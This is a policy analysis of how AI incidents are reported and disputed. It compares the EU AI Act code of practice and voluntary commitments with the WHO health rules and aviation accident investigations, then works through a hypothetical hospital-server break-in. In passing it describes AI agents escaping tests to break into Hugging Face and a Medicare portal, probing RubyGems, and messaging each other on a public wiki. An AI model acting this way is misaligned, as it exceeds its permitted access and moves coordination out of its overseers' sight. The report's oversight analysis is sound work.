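Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show that their own methods are adequate. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, says that signing reduces administrative work and increases legal certainty. The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that other developers may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also consider code commitments when setting fines.

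In return, a signatory gives up some room to argue. Meta could claim that three weeks is not an "undue delay" for reporting a cyberattack. It would be harder for OpenAI to make that claim, because it has agreed to report within five days. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI broke the Act, since breaking the code is not an offence in itself.

Signatories have also agreed that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, compares this to the EU's data protection rules, under which a company that reports a leak does not automatically face a penalty. But it says it is unclear whether the principle will hold in practice. This doubt seems justified, because the code does not stop the Commission from using the facts in a report as evidence.

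### The first four months of enforcement

The duty to report incidents dates from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face. The Commission has since moved in small steps:

- **Late August.** The AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August and represents some of the developers concerned.
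- **11 September.** A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
- **9 October.** The scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models, the European Commission says.
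- **By mid-October.** The AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily to be insufficient, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays from Euronews.
- **6 November.** The AI Office sent both companies further questions about their incidents.
- **24 November.** Both companies had replied, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

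More than 30 of the August requests, about copyright and transparency, went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. A separate set, about safety, went to developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler reports that the August requests were titled "Simple request for information", while Mondaq calls them legally binding. A company that receives a "simple" request about certain AI systems does not have to answer. But Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and says that the developer "shall supply" the information, so the requests are probably binding.

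By early December the Commission had not announced a finding or a fine. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect the Commission to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. A formal case could become a dispute between governments, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

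Conflicting news stories about OpenAI show how hard it is to judge whether a developer has reported every incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, to post messages to each other. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, and EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* linked the report to the wiki. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had disclosed only the Hugging Face attack, not the wiki incident. The quotations in EFE's story do not specify which incident the report covered, so Regnier may have meant Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential.

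The other incident involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a report on this. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

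Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which would explain why it reported a successful break-in at Hugging Face but not an alleged attempt at RubyGems. That reading may be correct, since a failed attempt might not lead to any of the Act's four results. The Commission could settle the question by publishing a decision or guidance, but so far it has mostly asked for more information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the AI Office had seen the companies' reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

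### Does the law cover a test that went wrong?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in tests or training, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not have to defend their conduct if this exemption covers it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

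The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Signatories of the code have also accepted that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before its release.

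The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into a real company's servers has reached the real world, but OpenAI could object that it had planned a closed test, and that an accident does not turn a closed test into a real-world one.

The exemption is most likely to apply to an experimental model that a company never sells, like the one that entered the Medicare portal. A test of a model that customers already use is harder to describe as research before release. The Commission also cannot use its strongest penalty, a recall, on a model that nobody has bought. An AI treaty meant to cover accidents in training should include them explicitly.

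### Hiroshima, Seoul and the White House

The remaining codes have no regulator. The G7 governments published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks called the Hiroshima Process. One of its 11 actions is to work towards sharing information about incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting framework for the code. Developers fill in a questionnaire about how they assess risks, protect their models and manage incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations answered in the first year, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

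The questionnaire covers a company's practices rather than each incident. A developer could accurately describe its incident team without mentioning that the team had spent a month investigating a break-in. The OECD does not audit the answers or hear complaints about them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. The signatories include Chinese and Emirati companies as well as American and European ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, but several companies missed the deadline and faced no consequences.

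Outsiders could easily check whether companies met that deadline, but a dispute over a threshold would be much harder to settle, because each company chooses its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and can later change the framework. If an outside laboratory concluded that a model had crossed the company's threshold for cyberattacks, the company could reply that the laboratory's tests were unrealistic. The commitments ask companies to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risks, but do not require them to accept an outsider's judgement.

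The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds an external auditor. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), its elements include internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

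An external auditor who has seen a developer's records could contradict its claims, which a reader of an OECD questionnaire cannot do. How much this helps depends on who appoints the auditor, which records the auditor may demand and whether the conclusions are published. A company that chose and paid its own auditor could replace one that asked difficult questions, and a critical report that went only to the board would not help a foreign government whose hospital had lost its booking system. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they have legal duties and can face regulatory action and lawsuits if they approve false accounts.

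The three texts cover different subjects, but most of the six questions have the same answer under each. Nobody outside the developer has a right to raise a claim and get an answer by an enforceable deadline. No body can make a finding that binds the developer, so the developer's own account stands by default. The consequences are bad publicity and perhaps lost customers. A foreign government can complain to the American government, and the accord's overseer might listen, but neither has to act.

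Regulators can still use a voluntary report as evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about safety might count as deception. In Europe, the AI Office can compare a developer's answers to the OECD with the developer's confidential incident reports, and send a binding request if they don't match. This gives developers some reason to be accurate, but it may also make their public answers vaguer.

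### Do penalties make developers say less?

Critics of voluntary reporting argue that a report has little value if nobody can contest it. Readers cannot tell a thorough company from one that left out its worst incident, so they have to discount both reports, and the thorough company gets little credit for its honesty.

Defenders reply that developers disclose more when they face no penalty for it, and the 2026 incidents give this some support. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach although no Australian law required it to, and Anthropic disclosed its break-ins voluntarily. In the EU, where disclosure was a legal duty, Euractiv could identify only one incident that OpenAI had formally reported.

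But this comparison is not very reliable. Telling a victim about a weakness in its server is different from filing a report with a regulator, and OpenAI may have believed that the other incidents fell below the legal threshold. Voluntary disclosure also often came late. OpenAI publicly confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September, more than two months after the edits stopped, and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Outside researchers revealed both the wiki and RubyGems incidents, and Google reportedly confirmed its incident only after a press report. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been open partly because they expected somebody else to find out.

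The defenders' argument is stronger against penalties for the incident itself than against penalties for hiding it. A developer that risks a fine whenever an agent escapes gives the regulator a case against it each time it reports honestly. Reporting becomes the safer choice if only silence and false statements are fined and there is a reasonable chance of discovery. Air accident investigators keep their inquiries separate from questions of blame for a similar reason, and Australia plans some protection for companies that report on time.

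The EU can fine a developer for giving the Commission a misleading answer or for assessing its risks badly. An honest incident report may be the best evidence of a bad assessment, so the planned cases will affect what other developers disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their incidents than Google or Meta. If the Commission fines OpenAI and Anthropic for what they disclosed but doesn't fine Google or Meta, companies will conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

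The Commission could substantially reduce a fine when a developer reports an incident early and accurately, and reserve the largest fines for concealment. Some penalty should remain, because otherwise a developer could neglect its security and escape any fine by confessing promptly. The Act already requires the Commission to consider a developer's code commitments when it sets a fine, so it could adopt this policy without new legislation. It would still need ways to discover unreported incidents. So far, outside researchers and journalists have done much of that work, without any right to see developers' logs.

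## Disease outbreaks and air accidents, where states deny or dispute an incident

Outside researchers found several AI incidents in 2026 that developers had not reported, but they had no international body to take their evidence to. Evidence of disease outbreaks can go to the World Health Organization (WHO). The *International Health Regulations* (WHO, 2005), which bind almost every country, let the WHO question a government about an outbreak that it has not reported or even denies.

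WHO's member states rewrote the International Health Regulations after the SARS epidemic of 2002 and 2003, which China had concealed for months. The old version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and relied on governments to report their own outbreaks.

### When a government must report, and when WHO may ask

Under Article 6 of the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of any event that may be an international health emergency. It must report an event if its officials judge that at least two of these are true: the event is serious, it is unusual, it could spread to other countries, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The text published by the Council of the EU requires notification within 24 hours "of assessment of public health information".

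The 24-hour period therefore starts when officials assess the event, not when the first patient falls ill, so a government could gain time by assessing slowly. An annex limits this by requiring countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. The two periods total three days, whereas OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it internally.

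Article 9 of the International Health Regulations lets WHO use information from other sources, such as news stories, doctors or other governments, when a government has not reported an outbreak. WHO must first assess how credible the information is, then ask the government concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government does not accept the offer, WHO may tell other states what it knows, provided the danger is great enough to justify this.

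No council has to vote on any of these steps. WHO must consider the government's views, but the government cannot block the request or the warning. One official, WHO's Director-General, can even declare an international emergency. If he and the government still disagree after 48 hours, he consults a committee of experts before deciding.

The Regulations protect informants less well. WHO must normally give states the information it receives, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor who reports an outbreak at her own hospital therefore risks being identified. An AI agreement would depend even more on insiders, so it should keep sources confidential by default.

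### Two denials in Tanzania

In September 2019, WHO received unofficial reports that a woman in Dar es Salaam had died of suspected Ebola. Tanzania's government said there was no Ebola in the country, but it did not share its test results or send samples abroad for confirmation. On 21 September, WHO published a statement listing what Tanzania had not provided. WHO still could not establish what had killed the woman, but other countries now knew that nobody outside Tanzania had verified the government's denial.

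On 14 January 2025, WHO reported a suspected outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in north-western Tanzania. The health minister replied that the samples had tested negative. On 20 January, the president confirmed a case, with WHO's Director-General beside her.

WHO had the same powers both times and could not collect samples without Tanzania's consent. Publicity may have helped in 2025, but Tanzania also had a different president by then, and further tests had come back positive.

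### The first days of COVID-19

The most important test came at the end of 2019. WHO's members later asked for an independent inquiry, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021) drew on hundreds of documents and almost 100 interviews. The main dates are well established:

- **31 December 2019.** WHO's office in China found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO staff also saw a media report about the same patients on ProMED, an online alert system, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021).
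- **1 January 2020.** WHO asked China to verify the reports.
- **3 January.** China replied that it knew of 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause.
- **5 January.** WHO informed other states and published a notice.
- **21 January.** WHO said there was evidence that the virus passed between people.
- **30 January.** The Director-General declared an international emergency.

China had to send WHO the information by the end of 2 January at the latest. Its reply was less than two days late, which is quick compared with most of the disputes over weapons. WHO's power to use outside reports also worked as intended, since it sent its request the day after it saw them.

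The content of China's information was a bigger problem. WHO's notice of 5 January repeated Chinese investigators' statement that they had no evidence of significant transmission between people. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published the genome until 11 January. The Regulations, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, specify some of what a government must send, including laboratory results and case numbers. But WHO could not search Chinese laboratories for results it had not received.

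WHO's power to warn other states over a government's objections was also of little help, because it applies only when a government rejects an offer of collaboration, and China never refused outright. A government can keep this power from applying by cooperating a little, and WHO then has a reason to avoid public criticism that might end the cooperation.

The Panel found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. It also criticised other countries that had cases by the end of that month and did not act. Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19* reports that China protested that the Panel was unfairly "judging" decisions made while officials were still trying to understand the disease. The objection is partly fair, because a government may honestly know little in the first week, but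 it does not excuse withholding a genome that laboratories had already sequenced.

Governments also have an economic reason to keep quiet. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations require states to justify such restrictions, but that did little to protect South Africa's tourist industry. If a country reports a dangerous AI model, others might similarly block its companies' products, so an AI agreement should limit what other parties may do in response to an honest report.

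### Few ways to enforce the health rules

Article 56 of the Regulations requires states in a dispute to first try negotiation, mediation or another peaceful method. They can then agree to ask the Director-General for help. A state may also declare that it accepts compulsory arbitration with any other state that has done the same. No state appears to have taken another to arbitration under this clause, even over COVID-19. A voluntary arbitration clause in an AI treaty would have few drawbacks, but this record suggests that states, including smaller ones, might not use it.

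A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, where all member states are represented. The Regulations contain no fines or sanctions.

WHO's members agreed in June 2024 to amend the International Health Regulations. WHO notified governments of the amendments in *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) on 19 September 2024, and the changes took effect a year later. They add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to help put the Regulations into practice. The committee must work in a non-punitive way, so it does not judge disputed outbreaks as a court would.

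The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its control over its own health policy. It had also given notice that it would leave WHO in January 2026. Amendments do not bind a state that rejects them in time, so different versions of the Regulations now apply to different countries. Both versions require states to report and reply within 24 hours, which limits the effect of the split. In an AI treaty, the same rule could leave one party free to train models that the others had since agreed to ban.

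### Who investigates an air accident

Governments can hide an outbreak for a while, but an airliner crash is hard to hide, so disputes over air accidents are mostly about the cause. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains rules for investigating accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member states, publishes the annex as *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (ICAO, 2024).

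The state where the accident happened must open an investigation, but it can delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional organisation, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Other states that may each appoint an accredited representative include the state that registered the aircraft, the airline's home state, and the states where the aircraft was designed and built.

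These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and bring advisers. When a Boeing aircraft crashes abroad, for example, Boeing engineers usually advise the American representative. Investigators get the company's expertise without putting the company in charge, and the company has to work through its government. An AI agreement could copy this quite easily. OpenAI's engineers could explain their logs to foreign investigators as advisers to an American representative, who would be responsible for their cooperation.

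For accidents that attract wide public attention, investigators should publish the established facts within 30 days. They later send a draft of their final report to the states involved. Under the 2010 edition of *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, those states had 60 days to comment. Under the current rules they have 30 days, with an extension to 60 on request, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA.

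If the investigators accept a comment, they change the report. Otherwise, the state that made the comment can have it appended. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, has the same arrangement in its national rules. The procedure requires neither a vote nor agreement between the two sides, and readers see both the investigators' conclusion and the objections to it.

EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic in 1999 with 217 people on board, and Egypt delegated the investigation to the United States. American investigators concluded that a co-pilot's actions had caused the crash. Egypt maintained that a mechanical failure caused it, and its comments appear with the American report. The two governments still disagree, but this did not stop the investigators from finishing their work.

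A state that disagrees with an accident report relies on the investigating state to follow the rules and include its comments. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, American investigators agreed that faulty flight-control software had played a part but thought the Ethiopian draft contained too little about the crew. Ethiopia's final report in December 2022 only linked to an outdated version of their comments. The Americans published the current version themselves.

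A more serious problem arises if the investigating state may have caused the crash. In January 2020, Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied this for three days, then admitted firing the missiles. But it kept control of the investigation, which blamed a mistake by the missile crew. Ukraine and Canada rejected the report as incomplete. Annex 13 allowed Iran to delegate the investigation but did not require it to.

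### Causes first, fault elsewhere

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The annex also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings outside the investigation. A national authority can release them if it decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the harm to future investigations.

A pilot who admits to misreading an instrument can help prevent another crash. If prosecutors could always use the admission against her, she would have good reason to say nothing. The same applies to an engineer who forgot to disconnect an AI test from the internet.

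If states disagree about the Chicago Convention, including whether one of them broke it, and negotiation fails, Article 84 lets any of them take the dispute to ICAO's Council. A decision needs 19 votes, a majority of the Council's 36 members, and a member cannot vote in its own case. Either side can appeal to the International Court of Justice. Article 88 requires ICAO's Assembly, which includes all member states, to suspend the voting rights of a state found in default.

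Unlike the procedure for disputes under the Health Regulations, this one does not need the accused state's consent once a case begins, because every party accepted it by joining the Convention. But it has no deadline for a decision, and until 2025 the Council had never ruled on the merits of a dispute.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people on board died. Ukraine had the right to investigate, but the separatists controlled the crash site and Russia was accusing Ukraine of firing the missile. Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. Russia, Malaysia, the United States, Britain and Australia also took part.

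The Dutch Safety Board reported in October 2015, 15 months after the crash, that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air missile had exploded beside the cockpit. It placed the launch site within an area of about 320 square kilometres in eastern Ukraine but did not say who had fired the missile. It also found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close its airspace before the crash. Russia disputed the findings on the warhead and the launch area. The Board published the comments it had rejected and its reasons for rejecting them.

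A separate criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the missile launcher used against flight MH17 to a Russian army brigade. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence and acquitted a fourth. The court could rule only on the men's guilt, and the Dutch and Australian governments wanted a ruling against Russia itself.

Australia and the Netherlands had therefore gone to the Council earlier that year:

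- **14 March 2022.** They filed their claim, according to ICAO.
- **March 2023.** The Council rejected Russia's objection that it had no jurisdiction. Australian Foreign Minister's *ICAO Council Decision on Jurisdiction in MH17 legal proceedings* welcomed the decision.
- **2024.** Russia stopped taking part, citing ICAO's refusal to hold an independent investigation and bias among most Council members, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *МИД России: Москва будет добиваться отмены решения по рейсу MH17* (2026).
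- **12 May 2025.** The Council found that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO described this as its first ruling on the merits of a dispute between members.
- **30 June 2025.** The Council gave its reasons in writing and ordered the three governments to negotiate over reparation immediately.
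- **18 September 2025.** Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice.

The case continued after Russia withdrew, but nobody answered the final arguments on Russia's behalf. In the old US–Soviet commission, either party could have prevented a meeting by staying away. *Eleven years since the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) notes that in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the downing.

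### What Russia argues on appeal

Russia's main defence is that the Convention does not apply in war. It argues that the Council had no authority over the case because Article 89 preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by a war. The Council read the article more narrowly. In its view, a military operation does not violate Article 3 *bis* if it complies with the UN Charter or the laws of war.

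In *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, Pezzano (2026) argues that a state that starts a war illegally should not be able to use the war to escape its treaty duties, because it would then benefit from its own aggression. But he accepts that this argument is hard to apply to the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014, which no authoritative body has found to be aggression. The UN General Assembly made such a finding only about Russia's invasion in 2022.

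An AI agreement will probably have an exception for national security, which an accused government could use to argue that the forum cannot hear the case. The International Court of Justice has already limited this tactic in aviation. In 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. They argued that the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization could not hear Qatar's complaint because the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), it held that the Council could decide an aviation dispute even if it was part of a wider quarrel.

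Russia also disputes the evidence, the standard of proof and the attribution to itself, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). Russia says the Council's procedure was unfair and that the order to negotiate exceeded the Council's powers. TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* reports that Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Council members were not independent judges but "merely representatives" of states. She is right, but Russia accepted such a Council when it joined the Convention, and its appeal goes to judges.

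The objection to the evidence is harder to dismiss, because the Netherlands brought the case after leading the Dutch Safety Board's investigation and taking part in the criminal one, and the Council relied on both. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the Court to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has never done in an appeal from the Council. He thinks it should still give some weight to the Council's view of the reports, because otherwise the Council's hearing would do little more than prepare the parties for the appeal.

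The case is still in its written stage. Russia filed its main arguments on 29 June 2026, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027, more than 12 years after the crash, to reply. In November 2026 Zakharova said that the Council's decision was frozen in the meantime, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Article 86 of the Convention supports her claim, because it suspends Council decisions during an appeal, except those on whether an airline is complying with the Convention. Russia therefore does not yet have to negotiate over reparation.

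Iran has used the same right of appeal. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took the 2020 shooting down of the Ukrainian airliner to the Council, which ruled against Iran on a preliminary objection in March 2025. Iran appealed a month later (International Court of Justice, *Iran files an application against Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom*, 2025). An AI agreement could avoid such delays by keeping urgent safety measures in force during an appeal and suspending only orders to pay compensation.

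### Using both devices for AI

An AI agreement could let its technical body act on outside reports, as WHO can. The researchers who said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems could then have sent their evidence to that body, which would have checked it and asked the American government for an answer within 24 hours. If the government refused to help, the body could have warned other states. The body should also be able to warn them if the answer omits important evidence, such as the agents' logs, so that a government could not prevent a warning by cooperating only slightly.

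False reports would be a risk, as they are in public health. A rival company could fabricate logs, and a warning based on them might damage an innocent developer. WHO must assess a report before acting on it, which reduces this risk, but AI investigators would need access to forensic experts to do the same within a day or two.

Investigating causes separately from fault would produce findings sooner. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon that brought down flight MH17 15 months after the crash, while the ICAO Council took almost 11 years to rule on Russia's responsibility. Airlines could use the Board's findings on airspace without waiting for that ruling. Investigators could also establish what had happened before anyone agreed on who was to blame, as in the chemical weapons cases in Syria.

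An inquiry into causes can never be fully separated from the question of blame, because its report can make the culprit fairly obvious. The Board named no one, but its findings on the launch area and type of missile narrowed the list of suspects considerably. A report that traced a break-in to one company's model would do the same. An AI agreement could therefore let the forum that later decides blame use server logs and other physical evidence from the first inquiry, but not what engineers had told the investigators in confidence.

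The agreement should also prevent the state that investigates an incident from later becoming the accuser. The Netherlands had good reasons to take on both roles, and nobody has shown that this biased its investigators. But it gave Russia an argument against the investigation that it would not have had if, say, Switzerland had led it. For AI incidents, the parties could choose a standing group of investigators and bar citizens of the victim's state and the developer's state from leading an inquiry. Both states could still appoint representatives, see the evidence and append their objections.

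## One disputed AI incident under each procedure

To compare the procedures, suppose that on 20 May the appointment booking system used by State A's hospitals fails for nine hours. Engineers at A's health service discover that an AI agent entered the system's server that morning from a network address belonging to a developer in State B. On 1 June, A's government complains to B's. The developer replies that a contractor set up a cybersecurity test wrongly and left it connected to the internet. State B says that nothing reportable happened, because the agent copied no patient records and the booking system failed during a routine software update.

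The developer's excuse concedes that its agent got into the server, whereas State B denies only that this mattered. The two governments still disagree on whether the agent caused the failure, whether the developer is responsible for its contractor's mistake, and whether anyone had to report the break-in. No single organisation holds all the evidence. State A's health service has the server logs and the update records, the developer has a log of the agent's commands, and the contractor has the files that show how it set up the test.

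### Why an alarm is not a finding

State A knows that an agent was on the server on the day the server failed. The strength of this evidence against the agent depends on how often the two would coincide even if the agent did not cause the failure, which people tend to underestimate.

Suppose an international body monitors 1,000 data centres, of which 2 percent are breaking the rules. Its monitor flags 80 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, it will flag 16 violators and 49 compliant sites, so only about 25 percent of the flagged sites will be violators.

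The body then runs a second, independent check on the flagged sites. It is positive for 90 percent of violators and 10 percent of innocent sites, so a violator is nine times as likely to test positive as an innocent site.

| | All sites | Flagged by the monitor | Positive on both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 20 | 16 | 14.4 |
| Innocent sites | 980 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Share that are violators | 2% | About 25% | About 75% |

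A negative second check would help too, since it would cut the chance that a flagged site is a violator to about 3.5 percent.

These figures hold only if the errors of the two checks are independent. If the monitor wrongly flags a site because of its electricity use, a second analysis of the same power readings may repeat the error. An interview with the site's engineers would be a better second check.

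The result also depends on the starting figure of 2 percent. If a fifth of all sites were breaking the rules, the first alarm alone would be right 80 percent of the time. Governments that distrust each other will start from different figures, so they can honestly reach opposite conclusions from the same alarm.

State A's alarm has the same weakness. If updates often crash the booking system, the agent's presence that morning may be a coincidence. The update records would be a useful second check because neither the agent nor the developer produced them, but A would have to let B's experts see them.

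### What to do with ambiguous evidence

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, roughly in order of severity. The mildest is a request for clarification, and they note that arms control studies recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle such requests. State A could ask the commission to obtain the agent's log and the contractor's files. The request does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so a 25 percent chance of a violation is more than enough to justify it.

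If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors can concentrate on the suspicious organisation. They might temporarily raise the rate of random checks on its chips, computing jobs or employees. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they make a facility recount its entire stock. A recount is slow and expensive, which gives the facility a reason to keep good records. In A's case, inspectors could examine every test the contractor had set up that spring to learn whether the open connection was a single slip or its usual practice.

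Inspectors can also ask to see more. Baker and colleagues propose that a compliance test normally give only a yes or no, to reveal as little as possible about the model. In an ambiguous case, the test could report more detail, and more people could look at the developer's records directly. The developer's own staff would look first, and foreign inspectors would read the developer's code only as a last resort.

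State A will suspect that the developer has edited the agent's log. One way to check is to run the model again on the same inputs and compare the results with the log. Language models often answer the same question differently, partly because their software uses random numbers, but Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to an exact repeat and think each has a fairly simple fix. For example, the developer has to record the random numbers and process the inputs in the same groups as before. A mismatch would suggest a false log, while a match would be good evidence that the recorded commands were real, though the developer could still have left out a whole session.

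Much of this technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. But they argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. If State B let them in, State A's engineers could read the log on the developer's own machines at its office.

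Baker and colleagues propose that, in extreme cases, inspectors could demand that a party switch off some or all of its AI computing while they investigate. In the example of the 1,000 data centres, pausing every flagged site would stop 16 violators and 49 innocent operators. That might be worth it if a violation could kill thousands of people, but not for a booking system that is already working again.

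The other is a penalty that is partial or applied only with some probability, to deter a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. The concern is sensible, but if a single alarm were enough to trigger the penalty, three out of four penalties would fall on innocent sites. A penalty would be easier to justify after several independent alarms about the same party.

### The case as a suspected breach

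For this comparison, we assume that A and B belong to every agreement but sit on none of their councils. We also assume that the older treaties have been adapted to forbid break-ins by AI agents and to require states to report them, while the AI texts stay as they are.

Under MIRI's 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, State B would have to acknowledge the complaint by the evening of 2 June and explain itself by 6 June. But the draft has no rule against break-ins, so State A would have to show that the test broke another rule. Its strongest argument would be that the agent was still learning, because the draft counts reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through repeated attempts at a task, as a training run. For a run above 10²² operations, State B would have had to submit the training code in advance and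 report later changes to the procedure. The contractor's mistake may have been a change that State B failed to report.

The draft's Technical Body could also demand saved copies of the model. It could pause the run because the agent's behaviour was worrying, even without finding a violation, but the United States or China could veto the pause. If the contractor was testing a finished model, these rules on training would not apply, and A would have no case over the break-in itself.

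Under the Chemical Weapons Convention model, State B would have until 11 June to answer. State A could instead demand an inspection of the developer's offices at once. Unless the council quickly voted the inspection down, inspectors could be inside about five days after the warning. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, State A could ask to send an observer with them. State B could refuse the observer, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their report, which goes to every party. The council would then decide whether there had been a breach.

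If the contractor's office were in State C, A would need a separate inspection request against C, whose government may never have heard of the test.

Under the Iran deal's procedure, diplomats would have until 6 July to settle the matter. State A could then notify the Security Council, and the penalty could take effect in early August.

If the penalty were a ban on selling AI chips to State B, a close ally of A among the permanent members could make sure it took effect by vetoing any resolution to stop it, whatever the contractor's files showed. The ban would also be far too large a penalty for a nine-hour failure, so A would probably only threaten to use it, and B might not believe the threat.

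### The case as a warning, a report or an accident

Now suppose State A is China, State B is the United States, and their planned incident channel is working. The two governments want the channel for warnings about serious incidents, which have to come from the side that knows about the danger. The American government thinks nothing serious happened, so it would send no warning, and China would have to use the channel to complain. The United States could then repeat its denial or not reply.

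The conversation would go better if engineers handled it, because they could understand a server log even if they had no power to obtain one. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

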